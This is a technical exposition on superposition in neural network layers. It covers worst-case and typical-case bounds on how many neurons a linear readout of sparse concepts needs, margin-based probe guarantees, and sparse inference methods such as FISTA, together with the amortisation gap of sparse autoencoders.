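"Of order" leaves out a constant, which can be large. For a random W with half as many rows as columns, Candes and Tao could guarantee recovery only if at most 0.023% of the coordinates were nonzero. In their numerical experiments at the same proportions, recovery worked up to about 17%, more than 700 times higher. They called their bounds overly pessimistic. The two figures also measure different things, because the theorem covers every sparse vector and an experiment can try only some of them.

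### Enough neurons for a linear readout

Garg and colleagues keep y = Wz and ask how many neurons are needed for linear accessibility to hold, with error below ε, for every k-sparse input with values between −1 and 1. They call this problem *linear compressed sensing*. They prove that order k² log m neurons are sufficient and order (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary, with constants that depend on ε.

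The proof that k² log m neurons suffice uses each concept's representation vector as its probe vector. Let all these vectors have length 1, and let μ be the largest absolute dot product between any two of them. Each active concept adds at most μ to the reading of another concept, so the total interference is at most kμ. This stays within ε if μ is at most ε/k.

It remains to find m vectors with such small overlaps. Garg and colleagues choose each coordinate at random as 1/√d or −1/√d. The dot product of two such vectors is the average of d random signs, and by Hoeffding's inequality it exceeds μ in size with a probability of at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds μ is below m² exp(−dμ²/2). This is less than 1 when d is above 4 ln m/μ². With μ = ε/k, a suitable set of vectors therefore exists for

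d = 4k² ln m/ε².

If five concepts are active at a time and ε is 0.5, about 8,300 neurons are enough for a billion concepts. Doubling the neurons squares the number of concepts, but allowing twice as many concepts to be active at once takes four times as many neurons.

Nelson, Nguyễn and Woodruff (2012) used a similar construction earlier for databases, in *On Deterministic Sketching and Streaming for Sparse Recovery and Norm Estimation*. Each server sends a short summary Wz of its records to a central server, which estimates how often each record occurs by multiplying the summary by the transpose of W. This is equivalent to using the representation vectors as probes. The error in each estimate is at most μ times the sum of the absolute values of the other entries of z. With at most k active concepts of size at most 1, that bound is again kμ.

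### Why a linear readout can't do with fewer

The proof of the lower bound must allow the probe vectors to differ from the representation vectors, so it isn't enough to show that too many vectors in a small space must overlap. The proof instead uses the m by m matrix M whose entry in row i and column j, b_i·w_j, is how strongly the probe for concept i responds to concept j. Since M is the product of an m by d matrix and a d by m matrix, its rank is at most d.

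If the readings are accurate, every diagonal entry of M is within ε of 1, and any k off-diagonal entries in the same row add up to less than ε in absolute value. M then resembles the identity matrix, which has rank m. The proof has to show that a low-rank matrix can't resemble the identity this closely.

The main tool is a theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon. Take an n by n matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries at most μ in absolute value, where μ is at least 1/√n and below 1/2. Its rank is at least a constant times

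log n/(μ² log(1/μ)).

Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, proves this in two steps. Suppose first that the matrix is symmetric and has rank d. It has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, and they add up to n, the sum of the diagonal. Their squares must then add up to at least n²/d. But the squares of the eigenvalues also add up to the sum of all squared entries, which is at most n + n(n − 1)μ². It follows that

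d ≥ n/(1 + (n − 1)μ²).

For a million rows and μ = 0.1, this gives a rank of at least 100.

The second step raises every entry to some power. Cubing leaves the ones on the diagonal unchanged and shrinks the other entries to at most 0.001, so by the first step the cubed matrix has rank at least 500,000. Cubing the entries of a matrix of rank d gives a matrix of rank at most d(d + 1)(d + 2)/6, so the original rank must be at least 144. Choosing the best power for each n and μ gives the theorem's log n factor.

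If Garg and colleagues applied this theorem to the whole of M, they would find only one pair of concepts with a large overlap. To produce an error, they need a single probe that responds too strongly to many concepts.

1. Suppose d is too small. By Alon's theorem, every group of m/(4k + 1) concepts then contains a pair in which one concept's probe responds to the other by more than ε/k.
2. Draw a graph with a point for each concept and an edge between the two members of each such pair. Every group of m/(4k + 1) points contains an edge. Turán's theorem, a classical result on how few edges such a graph can have, implies that it has at least 2km edges.
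3. Each edge stands for at least one large off-diagonal entry in M. There are m rows, so some row has at least 2k large entries.
4. At least k of these 2k entries have the same sign. Set the corresponding k concepts to 1 and all others to 0. The probe for that row's concept should read 0, but the interference exceeds k·ε/k = ε.

The graph in step 2 has the fewest edges when the concepts fall into clusters of about 4k + 1, with every pair inside a cluster connected. Each concept then has about 4k neighbours. Since an edge may represent interference in only one direction, probes have at least 2k large entries on average. Substituting μ = ε/k and n = m/(4k + 1) into Alon's theorem gives the bound on d, including the k², the log k in the denominator and the log(m/k).

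### Thresholds and activation functions

Garg and colleagues show that the lower bound has the same order even if a probe only has to exceed a threshold when the concept is present, rather than recover an accurate value. This weaker requirement may be enough for many concepts, because they are either present or absent.

To see why, we can rescale each probe so that it reads 1 when only its own concept is active. An input with no active concepts gives 0, so the threshold lies between 0 and 1. If k other concepts each add more than 1/k, they push the reading of an absent concept above the threshold. If they each subtract about that much, they can pull the reading of a present concept down to that of an empty input. A probe with 2k such entries can therefore fail, because at least k of them have the same sign, and the argument from Alon's and Turán's theorems applies with 1/k in place of ε/k.

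A neuron that adds a bias and applies an increasing activation function doesn't need fewer dimensions either, because a linear probe with a suitable threshold can separate any inputs that the neuron separates. The lower bound therefore also applies to neurons in the next layer.

This limit comes from requiring the readout to be linear. With infinitely precise activations, a single neuron could store any number of binary concepts. If their representation vectors are the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every combination of concepts gives a different total. A threshold on that total can read the concept with the largest number, because that number exceeds the sum of all the others, but no threshold can read any other concept correctly on every input.

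### When representation and probe vectors differ

In the construction with small overlaps, each concept is written and read along the same direction. Garg and colleagues show that this isn't necessary, and a simplified version of their example needs only two extra neurons. Start with nearly perpendicular vectors c₁, …, c_m of length 1, and define

w_i = (c_i, 3, 0),  b_i = (c_i, 0, 3).

The extra coordinates contribute nothing to b_i·w_j, so it equals c_i·c_j and every reading is as good as before. But any two representation vectors now have a cosine of about 0.9, so they point in almost the same direction, and the same is true of any two probe vectors. The cosine between a concept's representation vector and its own probe vector is only 0.1.

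A researcher who measured the angles between the representation vectors in such a layer would expect heavy interference but find none. The example is also relevant to sparse autoencoders, which give each concept one set of weights in the encoder and another in the decoder. According to Garg and colleagues, there has been some confusion about which set is the concept's "true" direction. The two sets needn't agree, because a concept's representation vector and probe vector can differ.

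These odd cases require long vectors. In the example, every vector has length √10, or about 3.2. If no representation or probe vector is longer than γ, the dot product of a concept's two vectors is at least 1 − ε and the product of their lengths is at most γ², so their cosine is at least (1 − ε)/γ². With γ = 1 and ε near 0, the two directions must nearly coincide and different concepts must be nearly perpendicular. This conclusion weakens quickly as ε grows. At γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound still allows a cosine of 0.55 between two concepts. The theorems also leave out noise in the activations, which a long probe vector amplifies.

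### A million concepts, a hundred at a time

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare linear and nonlinear readouts for a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once. They put the number of dimensions needed at about 920 for nonlinear recovery and about 20,000 for linear recovery. A typical language model layer with 4,096 neurons would have more than enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery.

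The figures 921 and 20,000 come from k ln(m/k) and k² ln(m/k)/ln k, respectively, with the unknown constants set to 1. The theorems give no reason to choose 1, or to use the natural logarithm. With base-2 logarithms, the 921 would become 1,329, while the 20,000 would not change because its formula contains a ratio of two logarithms. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations, recovery began to work at about twice k ln(m/k), which would put the nonlinear figure at about 1,840, still well below 4,096.

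The figure of 20,000 is less secure. The lower bound for readings within ε holds only if ε exceeds √5·k^(3/2)/√m, which is 2.24 in this case. A probe that always outputs 0 is never off by more than 1, so only an ε below 1 is useful, and the theorem doesn't cover the example. Garg and colleagues consider this restriction unimportant because they have in mind a k of order log m, and ln m is about 14 for a million concepts. The upper bound is also uninformative here, because at ε = 0.5 the formula 4k² ln m/ε² gives 2.2 million neurons, more than the number of concepts.

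Their theorem on thresholds nominally covers the example, since it assumes only k < √m. But the proof applies Alon's theorem to groups of m/(4k + 1) concepts with μ = 1/k, which requires m to exceed k²(4k + 1), or about 4 million in the example. Alon's eigenvalue argument closes this gap in the proof and also gives a number that doesn't depend on unknown constants. No paper states the numbers that follow, but they take only a few lines to derive.

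For any square matrix, symmetric or not, the square of the diagonal sum is at most the rank times the sum of the squared entries. Rescale the binary probes so that the diagonal of M consists of ones. In each row, the k largest positive off-diagonal entries must add up to less than 1, so their squares also do, and every smaller positive entry is below 1/k. For the negative entries the same holds with k − 1 in place of k. The squares in a row therefore add up to less than 3 + m/(k − 1)², and

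d > m/(3 + m/(k − 1)²).

With m = 1,000,000 and k = 100, a linear readout that is right on every input needs more than 9,500 neurons.

Reed–Solomon codes, which Nelson and colleagues list among the ways to build vectors with small overlaps, give an upper limit on the number of neurons needed. Each concept is assigned a different polynomial of degree at most 2, with whole-number coefficients from 0 to 210 and arithmetic modulo the prime 211, which allows about 9.4 million concepts. Each polynomial is evaluated at 201 points, and each point has its own 211 neurons, one for each possible value. A concept's representation vector has a 1 at the neuron matching its polynomial's value at each point, and 0 elsewhere. Two different polynomials agree at no more than two points. If each representation vector is also the probe vector, then with at most 100 concepts active, the readout is at least 201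 for an active concept and at most 2·100 = 200 for an inactive one. A threshold between these values is therefore right on every such input, using 201·211 = 42,411 neurons.

| Requirement for m = 1,000,000 and k = 100 | Neurons | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Different inputs have different activations | 200 | exact, for noise-free activations |
| Nonlinear recovery | about 920 | formula with the constant set to 1 |
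| Nonlinear recovery | about 1,840 | formula with the constant from simulations |
| Linear recovery | about 20,000 | formula with the constant set to 1 |
| Linear thresholds for binary concepts | between 9,500 and 42,411 | lower bound and explicit construction |

So the conclusion about a layer of 4,096 neurons still holds, at least for binary concepts, even though the formula behind the 20,000 figure doesn't prove it. If we apply the inequality only to the concepts whose probes are right on every input, we find that such a layer can have at most about 21,000 of them when k is 100. At least 97% of the million concepts would therefore have a probe that fails on some input.

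But the result depends heavily on k, the number of concepts active at once. With polynomials of degree at most 3 over the field of 64 elements, a layer of 64·64 = 4,096 neurons can represent 16.8 million binary concepts. The linear readout is at least 64 for an active concept and at most 3k for an inactive one, so linear thresholds are right on every input when at most 21 concepts are active. For a million concepts, the lower bound rules out a linear readout that is right on every input if 66 or more can be active at once. The case for a nonlinear readout in this example therefore depends on the figure of 100 active concepts, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues assumed rather than measured.

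### From the proofs to a real network

The lower bound proves that a linear readout fails on some input, but not that this input ever occurs. With W and the probes already fixed, the proof picks k concepts that all shift the same probe's output in the same direction. In real text, such a combination may be very rare or even impossible, for example if it requires a passage to be entirely in French and entirely in German. A network could learn to place its large overlaps between concepts that never occur together. When the set of active concepts is unrelated to the overlaps, positive and negative interference partly cancel, so fewer neurons suffice for typical inputs.

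Nelson and colleagues draw the same distinction for databases. If every record must be estimated to within μ times the total for all possible inputs, the number of measurements has to grow at least as fast as 1/μ². If W is random and the method only has to succeed with high probability on any given input, on the order of (1/μ) log m measurements are enough. With μ = ε/k, the growth in k drops from quadratic to linear. However, CountMin, the method they cite for this, takes a minimum in its last step, so it isn't a linear readout.

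The lower bound of order 1/μ² holds for every recovery method, so it also limits nonlinear readouts. Nelson and colleagues credit it to an earlier argument by Gluskin that Ganguly later rediscovered. Suppose the absolute concept values add up to at most k but can be spread over any number of concepts, as when a text touches faintly on thousands of topics. Any readout with error below ε, linear or not, then needs on the order of k²/ε² neurons, provided m is large enough. The reduction from k² to k log(m/k) therefore requires truly sparse inputs, and a long tail of weakly active concepts could remove it.

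The proofs also don't show that a network can carry out the nonlinear recovery. A standard method for minimising the sum of absolute values multiplies by W and its transpose at every step. With a million concepts and 4,096 neurons, W has 4.1 billion entries, about 20 times the number of weights in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model of that width. A network running this method would also have to hold a million intermediate values.

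The network might not need to recover every concept, though. Garg and colleagues note that a next layer with d₂ neurons computes only d₂ weighted sums, however many concepts the current layer stores, and they conclude that each layer probably does more than extract individual concepts. A network could compute the few nonlinear functions it needs without identifying which concepts are active. If it can't, the activations might still contain concepts that a researcher who knows W could recover but the network couldn't use.

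## Typical inputs and wide margins: when a linear readout is enough

Much of the interference cancels when the active concepts are unrelated to how the representation vectors are arranged. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves that order k log m neurons are then enough for a linear readout, whereas a readout that works on every input needs roughly k².

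### Adding up small random overlaps

Vompa assumes that the m representation vectors are independent random unit vectors, and uses each concept's representation vector as its probe vector. Without noise, the reading of concept i is its value z_i plus the sum of z_j(w_i·w_j) over all other active concepts j.

The overlap w_i·w_j is the component of w_j along the direction w_i. The squared components of w_j along d perpendicular directions add up to 1, and for a random vector they all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. A typical overlap is therefore about 1/√d, or 1/64 in a layer of 4,096 neurons. If ten other concepts are active with value 1, the interference is the sum of ten overlaps with random signs. Their variances add up to 10/4,096, so the interference is typically about 0.05, compared with 0.16 if all ten overlaps had the same sign. With k other concepts active, the typical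 interference grows like √(k/d).

With a million concepts, some readings will be much further off than is typical. Vompa shows that the interference in one reading exceeds t in size with a probability of at most

2 exp(−dt²/(2k)).

The proof bounds the average of exp(λ·w_i·w_j) by exp(λ²/(2d)) for every number λ. Because the overlaps are independent, these averages multiply when the overlaps add up, and Markov's inequality with the best choice of λ gives the result. Adding up the failure probabilities of all m readings gives at most 2m exp(−dε²/(2k)) for a tolerance ε. Setting this equal to a permitted failure probability δ and solving for d gives the noiseless case of Vompa's Lemma 1:

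d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

With this many neurons, all m readings are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ. If the activations also contain random noise, part of ε is reserved for it in the lemma. Reserving half quadruples the number of neurons, although Vompa points out that a fixed split is pessimistic because interference and noise rarely reach their limits at the same time.

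For a million concepts, an error of at most 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.01, the formula gives about 1,530 neurons when 10 concepts are active and about 15,300 when 100 are active. The worst-case proof by Garg and colleagues, which also uses random vectors, requires about 22,100 neurons for 10 active concepts.

### Almost every input instead of every input

In the worst-case proof, we draw the vectors once, and they have to work for every set of k concepts. In Vompa's theorem, we first fix a set of concepts and then draw the vectors, and the draw fails for that set at most 1% of the time. The draws that fail may differ from one set to another.

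If a layer of 4,096 neurons represents a million concepts as random vectors, the ten concepts that overlap most with a given probe each have an overlap of about 0.07. If all ten are active, they add about 0.7 to the probe's reading, enough to make an absent concept look present. But this is one of roughly 10⁵³ possible sets of ten, and a randomly chosen set typically raises or lowers the reading by only 0.05.

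A trained network has a single W, but we can still use a probability over draws of W to limit the share of inputs that fail, as long as the inputs come from a distribution unrelated to W. Averaged over draws of W, that share is at most 1%, so at most one draw in ten can fail on more than 10% of the inputs.

The second factor of k in k² comes from covering all sets of k concepts at once, which requires adding up the failure probabilities for every set and every pattern of signs. The logarithm of the number of these combinations is of order k log(m/k), and it replaces the log m in the lemma. For ten active concepts, this argument gives about 12,000 neurons, fewer than the 22,100 from the proof that limits each overlap separately.

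Typical-case guarantees have less of an advantage over worst-case ones if the vectors don't have to be random. For example, the polynomial construction from the worst-case section stores just over a million binary concepts in 31·32 = 992 neurons, using polynomials of degree at most 3 over the field of 32 elements, evaluated at 31 points. With ten active concepts, the reading is at least 31 for an active concept and at most 30 for an inactive one, so linear thresholds are right on every such input. With 100 active concepts, the same kind of construction needed 42,411 neurons, compared with 15,300 for random vectors that work on typical inputs.

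For typical inputs, though, no arrangement does much better than random vectors on average. If every probe is scaled to read 1 when only its own concept is active, the rank inequality from the worst-case section implies that a probe's squared responses to other concepts sum to at least m/d − 1, averaged over probes. If every concept is equally likely to be active and each active concept is randomly 1 or −1, the mean squared interference is at least k/d − k/m. Random vectors give about k/d, which is nearly the same when m is much larger than d. To reduce interference further, a network has to use information about which concepts occur together.

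### False alarms and missed concepts

A reading can go wrong in two ways. Interference on an inactive concept can make it look present, and interference on an active concept can distort its value or make it look absent. Vompa bounds the two risks separately:

- for inactive concepts, 2(m − k) exp(−dε²/(2k))
- for active concepts, 2k exp(−dε²/(2(k − 1)))

With 1,530 neurons and ten active concepts, the bound is 0.0099 for inactive concepts and about 0.00000001 for active ones. Nearly all the risk comes from false alarms, because inactive concepts outnumber active ones 999,990 to ten.

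Raising the threshold therefore helps. Some threshold separates the active from the inactive concepts whenever the largest interference on an inactive concept plus the largest error on an active one is less than the weakest active value. If all active values are 1, raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.62 reduces the number of neurons required from 1,530 to about 1,030, with the same 1% risk.

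Weakly active concepts are much harder to read. To detect a value of 0.1 with the threshold halfway, the error has to stay below 0.05, and because d grows with 1/ε², this takes 100 times as many neurons, or about 153,000. But weak concepts also cause little interference. Vompa's bound depends on the sum of the *squared* values of the other active concepts, which is at most k. Ten thousand concepts with value 0.01 therefore count as much as one concept with value 1. In the worst case, their absolute values add up instead, and they count as much as 100 such concepts. On typical inputs, a long tail of weak concepts thus does little harm to a linear reading of the strong ones, even though it could disrupt nonlinear recovery in the worst case.

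Vompa tested the theory on 40,000 simulated inputs for each combination of active concepts (2 to 24), total concepts (512 to 4,096), neurons (64 to 512), and tolerance (0.1 to 0.9). The active concepts were chosen at random and all had the value 1, with no noise added. When failures were rare, a bell-curve approximation of the interference closely predicted their frequency. For a million concepts with ten active, the same approximation gives a requirement of about 1,300 neurons, so the 1,530 from Lemma 1 is only slightly pessimistic.

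Vompa compared failure rates only where at least 100 of the 40,000 trials failed, so the tests cover only rates of 0.25% or higher. At 0.25%, with 4,096 concepts in 512 neurons, the lemma allows only four concepts to be active if the error must stay below 0.5. The million-concept figures extrapolate well beyond this range. The simulations also draw vectors and active concepts much as the theorem assumes, so they test how tight the bound is but not whether real networks meet its assumptions.

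### Labels that depend on many concepts

Each probe so far has read a single concept, but a label such as "this review is favourable" may depend on thousands. In concept space, such a label is the sign of a score c·z, with the threshold set to zero for simplicity. The natural probe vector is Wc, the sum of the representation vectors weighted by c. If W is random, the probe's reading equals c·z on average, with a typical error of about ‖c‖‖z‖/√d.

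Whether the label survives depends on how large the score is relative to this error. The *normalised margin* γ is the smallest value of

|c·z|/(‖c‖‖z‖)

over all inputs that occur. The reading is reliable if γ is several times 1/√d, so d has to be several times 1/γ². The total number of concepts doesn't enter into this comparison.

Suppose 5,000 concepts are kinds of praise and 5,000 are kinds of blame, and each review activates 100 of them with value 1. The label is whether praise outnumbers blame, so c has a 1 for each kind of praise and a −1 for each kind of blame. If every review contains only praise or only blame, the score is 100 or −100, and γ is 100/(100·10) = 0.1. In a layer of 4,096 neurons the typical error is about 16, so the probe is almost never wrong. But if some reviews contain 51 kinds of praise and 49 of blame, their score is only 2, γ drops to 0.002, and the probe gets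 about 45% of them wrong.

Mathematicians studied this problem before anyone applied it to superposition, because random projection makes large datasets cheaper to process. Blum (2006), in *Random Projection, Margins, Kernels, and Feature-Selection*, credits Arriaga and Vempala with first using such projections in the theory of learning. The survey states that order

(1/γ²) log(1/(pδ))

dimensions are enough for a linear boundary to classify all but a share p of the inputs correctly after projection, with probability at least 1 − δ. Most of the correctly classified inputs also keep a margin of at least γ/2.

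This result agrees with Vompa's for single concepts. If k binary concepts are active, z has length √k, and the reading of any one concept is 0.5 away from the threshold. Treating the threshold as the weight of an extra constant coordinate gives a normalised margin γ of 1/(2√k + 1) at best, so 1/γ² is about 4k and the number of neurons again grows linearly with k.

The margin has to be measured relative to the length of the input. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2012) show this in *Is margin preserved after random projection?* with four points in a plane. The positives are (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and the negatives are (−1, −1) and (1, −1). If we project the points onto a random line, the classes stay separate half the time. If we move the points sideways to −10 and 10, each is still at distance 1 from the horizontal boundary, but the classes stay separate only about 6% of the time, and at −100 and 100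 only 0.6%. In a neural network, the sideways coordinate corresponds to the other active concepts. As they get stronger, the normalised margin shrinks, even if the concept of interest keeps its value.

#### Keeping every input on the right side

The bound in Blum's survey grows without limit as p goes to zero, so it can't guarantee that a probe makes no errors at all. Shi and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a finite set of N labeled inputs. For any number η between 0 and 1, a random projection to more than

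(12/(3η² − 2η³)) ln(6N/δ)

dimensions leaves a margin of at least γ − 2η/(1 − η), with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million texts and δ = 0.01, this margin is positive with about 2,300 neurons if γ is 0.5, and with about 36,800 if γ is 0.1.

In *On Linear Separability under Linear Compression*, McVay, Liu and Narayanan (2022) cover every input that can occur, even if there are infinitely many. They use the ordinary margin, half the distance between the convex hulls of the two classes in concept space. They prove that the classes remain linearly separable if projection changes the dot product of any two inputs by less than the *square* of this margin.

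To see why, let p and q be the closest points of the two hulls and g the distance between them, and use W(p − q) as the probe vector. Before projection, the score (p − q)·z is at least g² higher for every positive input z than for every negative one. Suppose projection changes the dot product of any two inputs by at most η. Since p and q are averages of inputs (or limits of such averages), their dot products with an input also change by at most η, so the score changes by at most 2η. A positive input's score can fall by up to 2η and a negative input's can rise by up to 2η, so the classes stay apart if 4η < g², or η < (g/2)².

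If W has the restricted isometry property, this condition can hold for all k-sparse inputs at once. The same W then preserves every label that has a wide enough margin. But this guarantee requires many neurons. For the label "this binary concept is active", the bound by McVay and colleagues is of order k³ log(m/k) neurons, whereas the bound by Garg and colleagues is only of order k² log m for all the single-concept labels.

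A thin margin removes these guarantees, but a linear boundary may still exist. If the weights c lie in the row space of W, a linear probe reproduces the score exactly, however small the margin. Most labels don't meet this condition when m is much larger than d. In the 120-degree example with two active concepts, the margin was zero until we restricted the values to 0 and 1.

#### Finding the probe from examples

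The theorems show that a good probe exists, but a researcher who doesn't know W has to find it from labeled activations. Wide margins make this easier too. Blum cites the classic result that the Perceptron, an algorithm that adjusts its weights after each mistake, makes at most 1/γ² mistakes, regardless of the number of dimensions. In concept space, this bound is 100 mistakes if every review has only praise or only blame, but 250,000 if some reviews are split 51 to 49. Arriaga and Vempala (2006), in *An Algorithmic Theory of Learning*, likewise find that a constant number of examples is enough to learn a wide-margin boundary, however many attributes the inputs have.

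"Compressed learning" means training a classifier directly on the projected data, as researchers do when they train a probe on activations. In *Finding needles in compressed haystacks*, Calderbank and Jafarpour (2009) studied this for sparse data and support vector machines, which find the linear boundary with the widest margin. With high probability, a support vector machine trained on the compressed data comes close to the accuracy of the best linear threshold classifier on the original data. A probe can therefore predict a label without the sparse inference that recovers the individual concepts, provided that the label has a wide margin and the test inputs resemble the training inputs.

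### Explained variance and detection

In the geometry section's example, a threshold detects a rare concept even though regression explains little of its variance. If the concepts are uncorrelated with equal variance and W has rank d, that section's bound on explained variance becomes an equality, and the best linear readout explains on average d/m of a concept's variance. With d = 1,530 neurons and m = 1,000,000 concepts, that is about 0.15%.

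The identity follows from a formula in Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, for predicting one network's activations from another's by linear regression. If we replace the second network's activations with the concept values themselves, the best prediction of z is Pz, with

P = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W.

This is the projection from the geometry section, and its diagonal entries add up to d. The sparsity k doesn't appear in the formula because regression depends only on variances and covariances.

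Yet with the same 1,530 neurons and ten active concepts, Lemma 1 puts all million readings within 0.5 of their true values on 99% of inputs. For a binary concept that is active in 1 of 100,000 inputs, the mean squared interference (10/1,530, or about 0.0065) is about 650 times the concept's variance. Regression therefore shrinks the reading until an active concept gives about 0.0015 instead of 1. This is barely more accurate than guessing zero, but the order of the readings stays the same, so a threshold at half of 0.0015 detects the concept as well as before.

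The same effect can make two networks look different when they store the same concepts. Liu and colleagues simulated pairs of networks that projected 1,000 shared concepts through independent random matrices. Similarity scores fell as compression increased, as their formulas predicted. Some pairs that shared only part of their concepts scored higher than pairs that shared all of them but compressed them more.

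Accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction. The earlier example had a layer of 4,096 neurons and a million binary concepts, with 100 active at a time. With random vectors and random sets of active concepts, the interference is close to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.156. The figures below follow directly from that curve. No paper reports them, except for those that come from the earlier bounds and the identity.

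| Measure | Linear readout with 4,096 neurons |
|---|---|
| Probes that are right on every input | at most about 21,000 of the million |
| Average share of variance explained | 0.41% |
| Accuracy per concept, threshold 0.5 | 99.93% |
| Errors per input, threshold 0.5 | about 690 false alarms, almost no misses |
| Errors per input, threshold 0.7 | about 4 false alarms and 3 misses |
| Inputs with all million answers right, best single threshold | under 1% |

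The probe's accuracy of 99.93% is lower than the 99.99% it would reach by always predicting "no", since each concept is active in only 1 of 10,000 inputs. At a threshold of 0.5, about seven out of eight positive predictions are wrong. A test on equal numbers of texts with and without the concept would still show 99.93% accuracy, so a researcher could easily miss the problem. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lowers accuracy on that balanced test to about 98.7%, but on ordinary inputs it makes about 96% of positive predictions correct.

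So even with 100 active concepts, a linear readout can find nearly all strong concepts with few false alarms, although the worst-case bound rules out a linear readout that is always right. It still misses weak concepts. A concept with value 0.3 is less than two standard deviations above zero, so any threshold low enough to detect it would also flag tens of thousands of inactive concepts.

### When the active concepts depend on the directions

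These results assume that the representation vectors point in random, independent directions and that the set of active concepts is independent of those directions. Under these assumptions, an unusual combination of concepts is no harder to read out than a common one. Vompa's example is "Christmas in July". If the vector for Christmas is unrelated to the vectors for July and December, a text about Christmas in July causes no more interference on average than one about Christmas in December.

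A trained network may place "Christmas" near "December" because the two often occur together, so each makes the other easier to detect. A readout for "Christmas" that relies on "December" loses this help when the input mentions "July" instead. Such an unusual combination can also activate concepts whose directions overlap, because training does little to reduce overlap between concepts that rarely occur together.

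Small departures from randomness matter because overlaps of the same sign add up in proportion to the number of active concepts, k, while random overlaps add up in proportion to √k. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a typical random overlap is 0.016. If 100 active concepts had an average overlap of 0.005 with a probe, they would shift its reading by 0.5. With ten active concepts, the same shift requires an average overlap of 0.05.

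The margin theorems cover only the inputs that occur, so a trained probe can have a wide margin on its training inputs and still make errors on held-out combinations. If the vectors were random, the representation vector itself would be a safer probe, since it doesn't depend on the training combinations. However, using it requires knowing W.

Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative and acknowledges that their concept directions may not be uniformly distributed. A histogram of the overlaps between all pairs of directions wouldn't settle this, because it could look random even if the overlaps that cause interference, those between concepts that occur together, are strongly biased. If each of a million concepts regularly occurs with 100 others, those pairs make up only 1 in 10,000 pairs.

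## Synthetic experiments with known concepts

Researchers who choose W and the concept values can compare every estimate with the truth, which is impossible with a language model. They can also test what the theorems leave open, such as how well a readout works after training on a limited number of inputs and whether it still works on held-out combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared several families of readouts this way, with up to 10,000 concepts.

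### Finding the active concepts in an activation

If we know W, a standard algorithm for per-sample sparse inference, which minimises ½‖y − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, is FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. It starts with all concept values at zero and repeats three steps:

1. *Momentum.* Continue some way in the direction of the last change, to q = z + β(z − z_previous). The number β starts at 0 and grows towards 1.
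2. *Gradient step.* Compute the residual y − Wq, the part of the activations that q doesn't explain. Then change each concept value in proportion to the dot product of its representation vector with the residual, which gives q + ηWᵀ(y − Wq). The step size η must be small enough to avoid overshooting.
3. *Soft threshold.* Move every value towards zero by ηλ, and set it to zero if it would cross zero.

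The earlier text has a dog value of 2, a French value of 1 and activations of (2.6, 0.8). With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.625, the first round gives 1.56 for dogs and 1.31 for French, and the second gives 1.66 and 1.22. The French value starts too high because its representation vector overlaps with the dog vector, and later rounds correct this. The values settle at 1.94 and 0.94, each 0.06 too low because the penalty pulls them towards zero. The minimised function is convex, so the starting point doesn't affect the result. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, FISTA typically takes 100 to 300 rounds.

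*Matching pursuit* selects one concept at a time. It finds the representation vector with the largest dot product with the activations, uses that dot product as the concept's value, subtracts the concept's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. In the example, the dot products are 2.6 for dogs and 2.2 for French, so the method selects dogs first and gives it the value 2.6. This leaves (0, 0.8), and French gets only 0.64. Since the method never revises a value, the error of 0.6 in the dog value remains. A variant called orthogonal matching pursuit recomputes all selected values after each choice and finds the correct values, 2 and 1.

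An SAE's encoder has to do the same job in a single pass. A ReLU encoder replaces negative readings with zero, a JumpReLU encoder removes all readings below a learned threshold, and a Top-K encoder keeps only the k largest. The *amortisation gap* is the quality lost by using the encoder instead of solving the optimisation problem afresh for each input. As *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out, this gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return the optimal values for every activation.

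All these methods need a dictionary. Classical *dictionary learning* starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. It estimates the concept values with the current dictionary, for example by FISTA, and then adjusts the dictionary to fit the activations better with those values. If the columns of Y are the activations and the columns of Z are the estimated concept values, the best-fitting dictionary is

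YZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹.

Vompa uses this formula with a small stabilising term and then rescales every column to length 1. Each step is easy alone, but the joint problem isn't convex, so wrong concept values and a wrong dictionary can reinforce each other. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use FISTA for the concept values and call their version DL-FISTA.

### A proof that one pass is not enough

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that a one-pass encoder can't exactly recover every sparse input when there are more concepts than neurons and at least two concepts can be active together. Their argument uses the m by m matrix P = W_enc W, whose entry P_ij is the encoder's pre-ReLU output for concept i when only concept j is active, with value 1.

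- If only concept i is active with value 1, its output must be 1, so P_ii = 1.
- If concepts i and j are both active with value 1, the output for i must still be 1. Its reading is 1 + P_ij, so P_ij = 0.

P is therefore the identity matrix, which has rank m. As in the worst-case lower bound, this is impossible because P has rank at most d.

The condition that two concepts can be active together is necessary. If only one is active and the three vectors are at 120 degrees, the readings Wᵀy are correct for the active concept and negative for the other two. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the recovery is exact.

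The theorem requires exact values on every input, so even an encoder with tiny errors counts as a failure. It also doesn't rule out detecting binary concepts with a threshold, which can work on every input if the overlaps are small enough. O'Neill and colleagues contrast their result with earlier guarantees for ReLU autoencoders. Those results assume random concept values and encoder weights that start close to the true dictionary, and they guarantee correct detection only with high probability.

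O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap by simulating 16 concepts in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. When they trained encoders directly on the true concept values, an encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 neurons reached a correlation about 0.1 higher than the one-pass encoder. When they supplied the true dictionary instead, optimising the values for each input gave the best results. When they supplied neither, sparse coding, which optimises the values for each input and also learns the dictionary, beat the SAE by more than 10% on the concept values and about 10% on the dictionary. The gap was slightly larger in a test with 1,000 concepts, 200 dimensions and 20 active concepts.

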